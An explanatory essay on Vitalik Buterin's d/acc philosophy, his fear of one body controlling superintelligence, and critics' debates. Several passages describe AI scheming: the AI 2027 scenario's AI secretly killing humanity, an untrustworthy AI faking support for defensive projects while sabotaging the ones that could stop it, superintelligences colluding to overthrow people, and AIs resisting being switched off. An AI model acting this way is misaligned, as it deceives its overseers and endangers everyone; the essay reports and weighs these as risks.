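# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and the danger of centralized control over superintelligence

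## What d/acc is and what it was a reply to

d/acc is a programme for steering technology: speed up the inventions that help people protect themselves, and among those favour the ones that put nobody in charge. Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, gave the programme its name. The essay, some 10,000 words long, went up on his blog on 27 November of that year. Buterin is no AI researcher. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep in step so that its users need not trust any one company or government to keep it for them. He had spent about ten years trying to make something large run without a boss, and he brought that habit of mind to AI.

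### The quarrel he stepped into

Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read the essay as a response to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape. In October Andreessen had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which ran to 5,221 words according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Most of it professed faith in technology and complained about regulation. Andreessen wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and 404 Media quoted him calling deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

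The manifesto appeared during a dispute over how fast to develop AI. Supporters of e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, thought technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little steering. Their opponents thought advanced AI might kill everyone and wanted to slow it. Many of these opponents came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, called the dispute a civil war among people who had been going to the same parties six or twelve months earlier. Wiblin thought Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever reposted with approval.

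That November, the non-profit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed. Buterin told Wiblin that this was one of the things that made him write. He thought it was sensible to have a board that could stop the company from risking a catastrophe for profit. But five people made the decision on secret information and would not explain it until employees threatened to quit en masse, and the employees were siding with Altman, a billionaire. Buterin wrote that far too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best. So his essay was a reply to the safety camp as well as to Andreessen.

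### An optimist's exception

Buterin mostly agrees with Andreessen about technology in general. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century, which keeps rising despite visible dips during both world wars, and he thinks even a ten-year delay to progress would do enormous harm. He disagrees with Andreessen about where the gains come from. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels got cheap because decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He thinks the pursuit of profit would not have produced these results automatically, so people have to choose directions deliberately.

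Buterin calls AI "a new type of mind" and compares its arrival to humans overtaking monkeys and multicellular life overtaking single cells. People who dismiss worries about AI usually compare it to the printing press, the telephone and contraception, which all prompted predictions of doom that proved wrong. Buterin's worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Whatever goal such a system had, more resources and less chance of being switched off would help it achieve that goal, and humans are in the way on both counts. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Even if everyone survives, Buterin doubts that people could keep giving orders to something much cleverer than themselves, and expects them to end up as something like pets. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10%, and when he spoke to Wiblin he put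 it at 8 or 9%.

Buterin's case for this reclassification rests on where the trend leads, since he granted that AI had so far "absolutely been a tool". Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that people still run the world chess championship, even though computers play vastly better and competition is fierce. That is a fair objection to the idea that competition always pushes humans out, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, since a chess engine cannot act beyond the board.

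### Four words in one letter

The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. Differential means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Defence means favouring those that improve the offence-defence balance, the balance between how easy it is to harm others and how easy it is to protect oneself. Decentralization means that the shift towards defence must not rely on handing more power to central authorities, as Buterin put it in a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Democracy covers tools that help large groups reach decisions together. It fits least well with the rest, and Buterin admitted that he could be accused of shoehorning some of these tools in under defence.

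Defence and decentralization do not always go together. Some protections concentrate power. The need to keep out spam has left a few big providers in control of email, and hardly anyone can now run their own mail server. A more troubling example is the "freedom tag", a hypothetical device that everyone would have to wear, and that would upload video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. It might well stop a terrorist, but it would give great power to whoever controlled it. Mail-order DNA, by contrast, spreads a capability widely but makes it easier to attack people with an engineered virus. By 2023 a customer could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the result within five days. Buterin thinks many enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" also pay too little attention to defence.

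Buterin's d/acc resembles several older positions but doesn't fully match any of them. He calls it a subspecies of e/acc that is much more selective about what to build. He disagrees with e/acc most sharply about weapons. He argues that supporting military technology in general requires believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future, and he sees no reason to assume it will be.

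Buterin has two objections to simply calling for a pause. First, delay does harm, and without a global police force, whoever cheats gets ahead. Second, he thinks it is hopeless to tell engineers "you should just stop" when they would rather hear what to build. Even so, d/acc does not rule out slowing AI, and by January 2025 he was sketching a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a last resort.

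D/acc most closely resembles differential technological development, the idea from effective altruism that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more stress on liberal and democratic values, but this understates the difference. Someone who cares only about the order in which inventions arrive could accept one world agency owning all the protective ones, which a supporter of d/acc could not.

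### Mountains

Buterin ties the two conditions together because he thinks decentralized societies survive more easily where defence is easy. His first example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold great power, referendums settle major questions, and people often cannot name their president. Mountains protect the country, and it survived about four years of the Second World War surrounded by Nazi-held territory. He also cites Zomia, the Asian highlands where stateless societies long kept their independence. He contrasts both with the Eurasian steppe, where riders could attack from any side and people had to conquer or be conquered. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Good defensive technology would give everyone some of the protection that mountains provide.

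The examples support the narrow claim that a free and loosely governed society is more likely to last if its neighbours find it hard to invade, but a few regions are not enough to establish a general law of history. Buterin himself gives part of the credit to Swiss political strategy, and he notes elsewhere in the essay that local strongmen are free to steal and oppress where a distant ruler cannot reach.

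His other reason comes from an experiment that went badly at Gitcoin Grants, a scheme he was advising through which people in the Ethereum community jointly fund projects of public value. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that leaderless groups are much better at rewarding than at punishing, for which mob justice is the standard warning, and that protection can reduce the need for punishment. If vaccines come quickly, nobody has to go after superspreaders. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to chase each hacker. This argument seems stronger than the one from geography because its mechanism works inside a country as well as at its borders.

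### Four fields of defence

Buterin first divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits the world of atoms by size, into large-scale physical defence and biological defence. He splits the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Protection against a thief who breaks into a wallet is cyber defence, because nobody disputes that the thief is the attacker. The attacker is less clear in scams and misinformation, and he calls protection against them information defence.

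Buterin's favourite examples of large-scale physical defence are technologies that help people get by without supply chains, rather than missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains. Starlink, the satellite internet service, kept Ukraine connected after the invasion with little equipment on the ground, but it is an awkward choice for d/acc because one company owns the satellites. Buterin also wants solar panels and batteries on every house, which would make people less dependent on supply chains without giving one company control.

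The simplest example in biology is clean indoor air. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that filters or ultraviolet lamps could cut the time an average virus particle spends in a room from perhaps an hour to a minute. He imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and guessed that filtering alone might bring that down to nine or fewer. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and the disease would still spread fast if each person infected nine others. He therefore also wants wastewater testing to detect outbreaks early, and vaccines that a village could make for itself. None of these measures depends on anyone ordering a lockdown.

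His cyber example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A website could use such proofs to keep out bots. A visitor's software checks the government's digital signature on a passport and produces a proof that the visitor is a unique citizen of some country, without showing which citizen. The software also produces an identifier that is the same every time that person runs it, so the site can refuse them a second account without learning who they are.

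Community Notes, on the social network X, is his model for information defence. Users write corrections to other people's posts and vote on them, and the system looks for notes that people of opposing politics both rate well. It gives every note a score for helpfulness and another for polarity, and every user a score for friendliness (how readily they approve of anything) and another for polarity. Leaving out a constant, it then looks for the scores that best fit this equation across all the votes:

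vote ≈ friendliness + helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its votes and its helpfulness stays low. Buterin read the top-scoring notes and found that the method worked roughly as it should. One note corrected a Stephen King post that had given a monthly Covid death toll as a daily one. The method's main weakness was its speed, and during the war in Gaza some notes arrived a day late, after readers had made up their minds.

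### The trouble with "defensive"

d/acc depends on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, and Buterin knows that the line between them blurs. Nuclear weapons favour attack, he writes, while nuclear power helps people flourish and favours neither attack nor defence. Both use much the same physics, so one has to classify particular uses and devices instead of whole branches of science.

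Nielsen still thinks this is "surprisingly difficult". Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. It isn't enough to call a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another country, and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. A group can also withhold a vaccine and let its rivals die. The vaccine is obviously still not a weapon, but this test doesn't explain why. Nielsen often finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though he grants that people who spread falsehoods frequently believe they are doing it for everyone's good.

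Decentralization deals with much of the vaccine objection to d/acc. A vaccine is hard to withhold when its recipe is public and any modern clinic can make it, and Buterin has insisted on open-source work from the biomedical projects he funds. Nuclear deterrence is a harder case, because a warhead may protect its owner by threatening mass slaughter, and sharing the technology doesn't improve that. Conventional arms raise a similar problem. Buterin admires how cheaply Ukraine, with almost no navy, destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but he warns that someone who takes up military technology for Ukraine's sake may find a very different war going on a year later.

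His general reply is that "freedom" has blurry edges too, and people still find it worth defending. That is good enough for a philosophy, but it is less help to a funder who has to decide on an application.

### What existed by January 2025

The 2025 essay lists progress on open-source vaccines, growing recognition that indoor air matters, and open-source imaging tools for medicine. It also includes zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes, the continued success of Community Notes, and a breakout year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

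Most of this work was under way before d/acc had a name. Balvi, the fund behind much of the biological work, dates back to 2021, when Buterin received a large number of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. He gave a large share to a Covid relief effort in India, expecting it to raise $25 million at most. It raised about $470 million, and part of that became Balvi. Buterin acknowledges the general problem of people relabelling existing work. He told 80,000 Hours that when he praises something on his blog, Ethereum developers' response tends to be 10% changing their behaviour and 90% redescribing what they were already doing.

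Nielsen had also asked who would pay for safety. Safety is a public good, and markets supply too little of it. He pointed out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin answered in 2025 with "deep funding", a scheme that divides grant money among projects but doesn't raise it. Human jurors compare a small random sample of projects two at a time, and rival AI models fill in the remaining comparisons. The scheme then allocates the money according to the blend of models that agrees best with the jurors.

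The essay led Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, to open a programme for founders of defensive companies. It covered 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. The essay also led to a day of talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, which Buterin and three others organised in November 2024. The speakers announced for Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* included Jay Baxter of Community Notes and Shayne of Polymarket, a prediction market, and the themes ranged from pandemic prevention to brain technology. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk and later sat on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. He was most pleased that people from such distant fields seemed to enjoy hearing about each other's work.

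## Why Buterin fears a single controller of superintelligence

Buterin insists on decentralization because he thinks AI could remove the practical limits that have always constrained rulers. Even the worst governments have lacked the attention and the willing people to control everybody, but a government with superintelligence might have both. He therefore disagrees with many people who share his fear of extinction, because their plans often entrust the technology to a single controller, meaning a company, government or international body that alone commands the most powerful AI.

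### The emperor used to be far away

Buterin begins with the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." An emperor couldn't watch a large territory himself. He sent officials, who diluted his orders, so some places stayed fairly free. Modern transport made distance a weaker protection in the twentieth century, and Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s were partly a result.

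Mass surveillance used to require people to read the files and listen to the telephone calls. AI can do that work. Buterin noticed that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" keep control of a whole country. He told 80,000 Hours that Russia already does something like this. The police let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who came, and knock on their doors at two in the morning, days or months later. He believes the Russian army used the same method in the parts of Ukraine it seized in early 2022.

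Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Buterin credits humans in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says that Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov each chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. Rulers must also give the public an excuse for war. Buterin quotes the pseudonymous writer 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight for living space.

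A dictator with an army of robots doesn't have to persuade soldiers to fight. In Buterin's example, a dictator gets drunk at ten in the evening, gets angry at eleven because people are being mean to him on Twitter, and has his robots attacking a neighbouring country before midnight. Nielsen admitted in 2023 that he had largely missed this point. He had thought that even dictators need political legitimacy, especially when a war lasts for months or years, and he agreed that they might stop needing it.

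Finally, opponents of past tyrannies could hide, regroup and wait, but Buterin thinks a regime that can watch everywhere and never depends on anyone's cooperation could stay in power forever.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from surveillance to oppression. Nielsen says that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, and he is puzzled that they don't behave much worse. He is largely unconvinced by the usual answers, that these companies have no police and that customers can leave, because it is so hard to opt out. A better answer may be that courts, elected governments and rival firms still constrain all of them. That would support Buterin's fear, since a single controller of superintelligence might soon have nobody left to constrain it.

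### Plans that rely on one body

Buterin thinks the usual proposals for making superintelligence safe lead to a minimal world government run with AI. His main example is the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), published the month before his essay. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term leading developers use for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

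The plan works by limiting computing power. Member countries would make cloud-computing companies block any outside attempt to train a model with more than a suggested limit of a trillion trillion calculations. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them or the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Inside the consortium, researchers would start from models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones they could prove safe. Once they had succeeded, they would slowly build more powerful ones, and if the proofs failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work cut off from the internet, under secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. Every member country would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries. Later systems might automate a large share of paid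 work.

Buterin says such a body would have "a natural path" to becoming a world government. He doesn't describe the path, but the plan suggests one. The consortium's members would police the international chip trade. The consortium would own the only machines capable of doing most of the world's work, and would need a way to decide what each country got from them. A dissatisfied member couldn't build a competitor, because competitors would be illegal.

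Supporters see the same arrangement as a gain for democracy. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, promises the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI and would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe and beneficial. That might well be better than a few companies racing each other in private. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain who would vote on what, or how members could remove the people in charge. They admit that centralizing research could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. That would bring in more ideas, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the consortium more power over it.

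The pivotal act is a more modest plan. Someone builds a powerful AI to take a single action that makes later catastrophe much less likely, then shut itself down and leave humans in charge. Buterin's example for 80,000 Hours was an AI that completes the whole d/acc programme and burns every chip farm, to give humanity a couple more decades. Supporters argue that such an AI would be easier to build and agree on than one that governs. But a small group would still have to choose the act for everyone, and everyone else would have to trust the AI to shut down.

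Buterin takes the case for central control seriously. Under central control, someone could actually press the kill switch if an AI turned dangerous, and countries and companies would not be racing each other, each expecting the winner to take over the world. Wiblin added that armies might feel less pressure to adopt AI quickly. He fears AI that escapes human control slightly more than he fears totalitarianism, and is more inclined to accept some centralization as the lesser evil.

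The two men traced part of their disagreement to where they come from. Wiblin grew up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, under authorities that made mistakes but mostly meant well. Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia". He also argued that people who imagine a world controller tend to picture their own government in the role, and he asked them to imagine picking a major government at random instead, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Governments distrust each other in the same way, which he sees as part of the reason many countries ban American technology. This distrust is a practical problem for MAGIC, which needs those same governments to join, and whose designers set aside the question of political feasibility.

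Some central monitoring may be unavoidable. Nielsen observes that surveillance is fundamental to fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but that the people who watch gain power over the people they watch. He calls reliance on trusted authorities "a single point of failure". He would prefer systems designed to limit what the watchers can learn, such as cryptographic methods for nuclear inspections. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build such systems in general.

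### What the OpenAI board could not do

Buterin saw the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as a small-scale test of central control, since the board had roughly the role that safety advocates want a controller to have. He called the structure "an abject failure" because the board was accountable to nobody.

The same events allow almost the opposite reading, that the board failed because it had too little power. The employees threatened to leave, and the company was worth little without them. This reading makes the affair weaker evidence that small boards are dangerous, but it fits Buterin's wider argument quite well. The employees could overrule the board only because OpenAI needed them, and a future board could ignore them if AI did their jobs.

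### Monopoly or delay

In November 2023, Buterin also polled his followers on three platforms about AI too dangerous to release to everyone. Respondents chose between giving one body a monopoly with a ten-year head start and delaying the technology by ten years for everyone. On each platform, he ran a separate poll for each of three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

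Buterin acknowledged that each poll was small, but thought the uniform results made up for it. Nielsen objected that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they would be expected to oppose central control. Repeating the question on other platforms doesn't solve this if the same kind of person follows him on all of them. We can't infer public opinion from the polls, both because of who follows Buterin and because the polls left out anyone who wanted neither option.

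Buterin was surprised by how strongly people who like technology favoured delay. This led him to think that licensing schemes had met popular resistance precisely because they would confine advanced AI to fewer developers. He wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, together with a rule that developers must open-source the models that remained legal. That would reduce the profit motive and give more people access.

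### Why many AIs may become one

The obvious alternative to a single controller is what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many advanced AIs compete so that none dominates. Every country might have one, and perhaps every company and person too. He agrees that any ordinary theory of politics would favour this, but doubts that it would last.

Part of his doubt comes from running Ethereum, whose community tries hard to prevent any one program or group from dominating the network. One program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. Outside Ethereum, Buterin notes, many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. Nielsen agrees, and says he is "very skeptical" of arguments that rely on several centres of power, because information industries so often have one big winner.

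The other part is about how AI might improve itself. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, so an AI that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the percentage lead grows. For example, if each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, the stronger is at about 9 when the weaker reaches 5, and at 110 when the weaker reaches 10. A sudden discovery could have the same effect if whoever made it used it to find every other improvement first.

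Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists what would make the leading project more powerful relative to everyone else: how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how little the project needs outsiders. It concludes that current evidence can't rule out a very fast and concentrated takeoff. The model in the last paragraph also ignores the possibility that rivals copy the leader, which would slow or stop the divergence.

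The most awkward part of Buterin's position is that, if he is right about self-improvement, refusing to appoint a controller doesn't prevent one from emerging. The winner of a race may simply become the controller, with no treaty and no obligation to share anything. He told 80,000 Hours that carrying on as now and nationalizing AI could both end in totalitarianism. He also thinks that even if a balance among superintelligent AIs held, humans would end up as their pets.

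### Merging with the machines

Buterin's preferred solution is to make people part of the superintelligence. The first step is software in which a person and an AI keep correcting each other's work. He had found that getting an AI to draw exactly the picture he wanted could take 20 rounds. The next step is brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer and could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps include biological changes to the brain and eventually uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer.

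Buterin favors merging humans with AI because he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually, unless a world government becomes strong enough to stop every small group with a few processors. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than a human, too fast for anyone using a keyboard to keep up. If superintelligence is going to run the world, he would like it to be human. He also thinks merging could be safer, because people who take part in every decision have less reason to hand the planning over to a machine.

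Wiblin doubted that brain-computer interfaces would arrive in time, since dangerous AI might be only five or ten years away. He also thought the human half would be useless, like a bird with a plane built around it to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence involves politics and deception, which evolution has prepared humans for rather well. He added that developers already build AI around humans in a sense, since they train it on huge amounts of human writing and video. This is a decent argument that human minds contain something useful, but it doesn't show that a living human would remain useful after an AI had learned it. Buterin admitted that competition might eventually favour minds that were less and less conscious.

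Nielsen raised a problem closer to the question of who is in charge. He thinks technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. His web browser is open source, so anyone may legally modify it, but hardly anyone has the skill or the time, and he is stuck with what he gets. Someone with an implant would depend on its makers far more intimately. Buterin had seen some of this danger, and wanted an open-source movement to lead the work on implants because they could read and write people's thoughts, but Nielsen's example suggests that open source may not be enough to give users control.

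A superintelligent assistant might give people back some control by rewriting software on request. Nielsen expects this to help only a little, because specifying what you want takes skill, as it does when directing a film. By 2026 he had added that brain-computer interfaces might speed up the technology race, and he wasn't sure whether enhancing humans would reduce or increase the underlying danger. Merging with AI at best addresses the fear of becoming pets, and it doesn't prevent a few companies from controlling the merger.

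### Spreading the technology by law

In late December 2025 Buterin published an essay calling for mandated diffusion of technology, so that new capabilities spread instead of staying with whoever has them first. The proposal follows from his experience with Ethereum, where power spread only because people worked to spread it. It also directly targets the leader's advantage, and a government could impose it without controlling a superintelligence.

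A rule that takes years to pass and enforce will come too late if a lead can become decisive within months. A national law also applies only within one country, and a worldwide one would need some of the international institutions that Buterin distrusts. Diffusion spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so it makes sense only if people can defend themselves against others who might misuse them.

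In 2024 Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI regulation should explicitly exempt anything that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. People could then keep their data private and adapt models to their own needs, while governments concentrated on the largest systems. He accepted that this approach would work only temporarily, because one day a laptop will be able to run a superintelligence.

In April 2026, Buterin debated these questions with Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic and helped found e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Eddy Lazzarin hosted the debate on a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z. The firm's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists the topics as whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source and decentralization affect who benefits.

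Buterin accepts much of the case for e/acc, which he summarized in 2023 from Verdon's own account. He thinks regulators approve drugs far too slowly, and he blames the same caution for delaying Covid tests and malaria vaccines. Like much of the pro-AI camp, he also fears centralized power. Wiblin described many in that camp as more afraid of centralized power than of AI itself, which is why they are hostile to proposals for an international consortium or for monitoring all computing power.

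They disagree about whether to steer AI development, because Buterin thinks an unsteered race could itself produce the single controller that both sides fear. He also worries that people who build AI easily convince themselves that only AI built by others is dangerous. His example is OpenAI, whose founders set out to keep Google from controlling the future of AI.

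## Whether defence can keep pace with superintelligence, and what to do if it cannot

Buterin's alternative to a single controller depends on protective technology that works and is ready before the danger arrives. Critics doubted both conditions as soon as he published the idea. Some of their objections apply to any dangerous technology, and others apply only to AI.

### Who pays, and what if no defence exists

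When Nielsen asked who would pay for safety, he wanted to know how d/acc would change the market itself, as a carbon price does. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if Covid vaccine makers had earned ten times as much, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. In 2025 Buterin conceded that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary. So d/acc calls for goods that markets already supply poorly, while ruling out some of the usual ways of charging for them.

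Nielsen's larger worry, which money wouldn't solve, is that there may be "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. He observes that people have usually learned to govern dangerous technologies, and that worse threats have prompted stronger responses, but such recipes could break this pattern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with this kind of weakness a vulnerable world. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from things in a kitchen cupboard, one angry person in a million would be enough to destroy most cities, and no treaty would stop them all. Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection would probably be for nobody to learn the recipe.

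Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, d/acc offers no defence against them, and its preference for open research could make things worse. Nielsen calls d/acc a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem.

### Why AI might favour attackers

Other readers of the 2023 essay worried that AI inherently helps attackers more than defenders. One argued that training an AI to manipulate people is straightforward, while training one to protect them from manipulation is much harder. A scammer's AI can learn from whether the victim pays, but a protective AI has to judge what the victim would want after thinking it over. The same reader expected AI to concentrate the economy, because copies of one AI can coordinate more easily than people can, which would let one system profitably take over much more of it.

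Another reader pointed out that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole, Buterin's examples of problems that technology caused and people fixed, all lasted for years before anyone solved them. People would not have that time if the first failure killed everyone.

Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a partial answer in 2024, saying that attackers can have the advantage in one field without causing disaster, because strong defence in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but he wasn't sure that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A listener asked how secure computers would compensate for an engineered plague, and pointed out that nuclear weapons give attackers an enormous advantage today. The listener's objection seems stronger, because an attacker can pick the weakest field. Defences compensate for each other only when an attack has to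 get past several of them, as when someone must hack a laboratory before making a virus.

### The argument over AI 2027

In July 2025 Buterin tested his ideas against AI 2027, a scenario about superintelligence over the following five years that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published that April. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and commented on it point by point.

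In the scenario's worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain builds an AI it wrongly believes is on humanity's side. A later system, Consensus-1, covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin accepted the scenario's speed for the sake of argument. He objected that it makes the leading AI godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. Since the scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he thought ordinary people should have far better protection too. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

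Buterin roughly estimated that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. In the plague he imagined for 80,000 Hours, each infected person would infect 18 others without these defences. With them, each would infect one, the threshold between an epidemic that grows and one that shrinks. In the earlier interview he had guessed that filtering might only halve transmission, which would leave each person infecting two others. He hoped that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI from attacking at all, though he didn't promise a clean human victory.

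This hope holds only if Consensus-1 does not run every local police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is unnecessary. To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Anyone a superintelligence tried to persuade would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable.

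Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario no such helper exists. Nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the AI checking for manipulation would be untrustworthy too. The leading companies absorb their rivals or drive them out of business. He feared that any trustworthy rival that survived would lose if it were even six months behind, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He also thought that protecting France's power grid from hackers would achieve little if France then had to fight a robot army built in America and China.

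The researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would take years. Kokotajlo expected that an untrustworthy AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could catch it by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own 50, and looking for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replied that the staff would be like the public today, who don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't tell whether its conduct is reasonable or sinister. He thought some of the staff would grow suspicious but wouldn't persuade enough of the others.

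Having several superintelligences might not help either. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if all of them were untrustworthy, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and share what they gained. Davidson thought one of them might betray the others if people offered it more. Finnveden agreed that people should try this, but doubted that they would credibly promise a large share of the world's future resources.

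Buterin also argued against the usual remedy for a vulnerable world, one dominant power watching everybody, because a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where there is a choice, but noted that societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time were trustworthy.

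The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had described, that a slower arrival would give defenders more time, and that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous. They mostly disagree about whether a trustworthy AI will be close behind the leader. Buterin's defences depend on this, but he has also argued that the strongest AI may pull away from the rest, which is the situation he most fears and the one in which his defences would be weakest.

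Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of building superintelligence, questioned whether people would build the defences even if they could. He asked where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His objection again raises Nielsen's question of who would pay for such defences.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Buterin is unusually optimistic about computer security. He expects attackers to do well at first, while they have AI that finds flaws and developers don't. He expects developers to later use the same tools to find flaws before releasing their software. He also expects AI to help with formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what its specification requires. His evidence includes a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but this is weak evidence because it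 comes from a survey he had an AI compile.

By late 2026 there was better evidence. On 7 April Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a ledger of the results.

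VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 37,966 entries in that ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The security firm wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. The review, which Poireault covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted another 4,866 flaws reported to the people who maintain the software. Most of the findings had therefore not reached anyone who could fix them, so it is fairer to judge maintainers only on the flaws that were fixed or reported. About 4% of those were fixed, which is still very low.

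The delay starts with checking candidate flaws, before anyone writes a fix. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000 by hand. The new service offers free scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck objected that it shifts the work of checking onto maintainers, and noted that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

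AI can write repairs too, but it hasn't done so reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a repair as successful if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, and their repairs often blocked only some of the known exploits. Six flaws is a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

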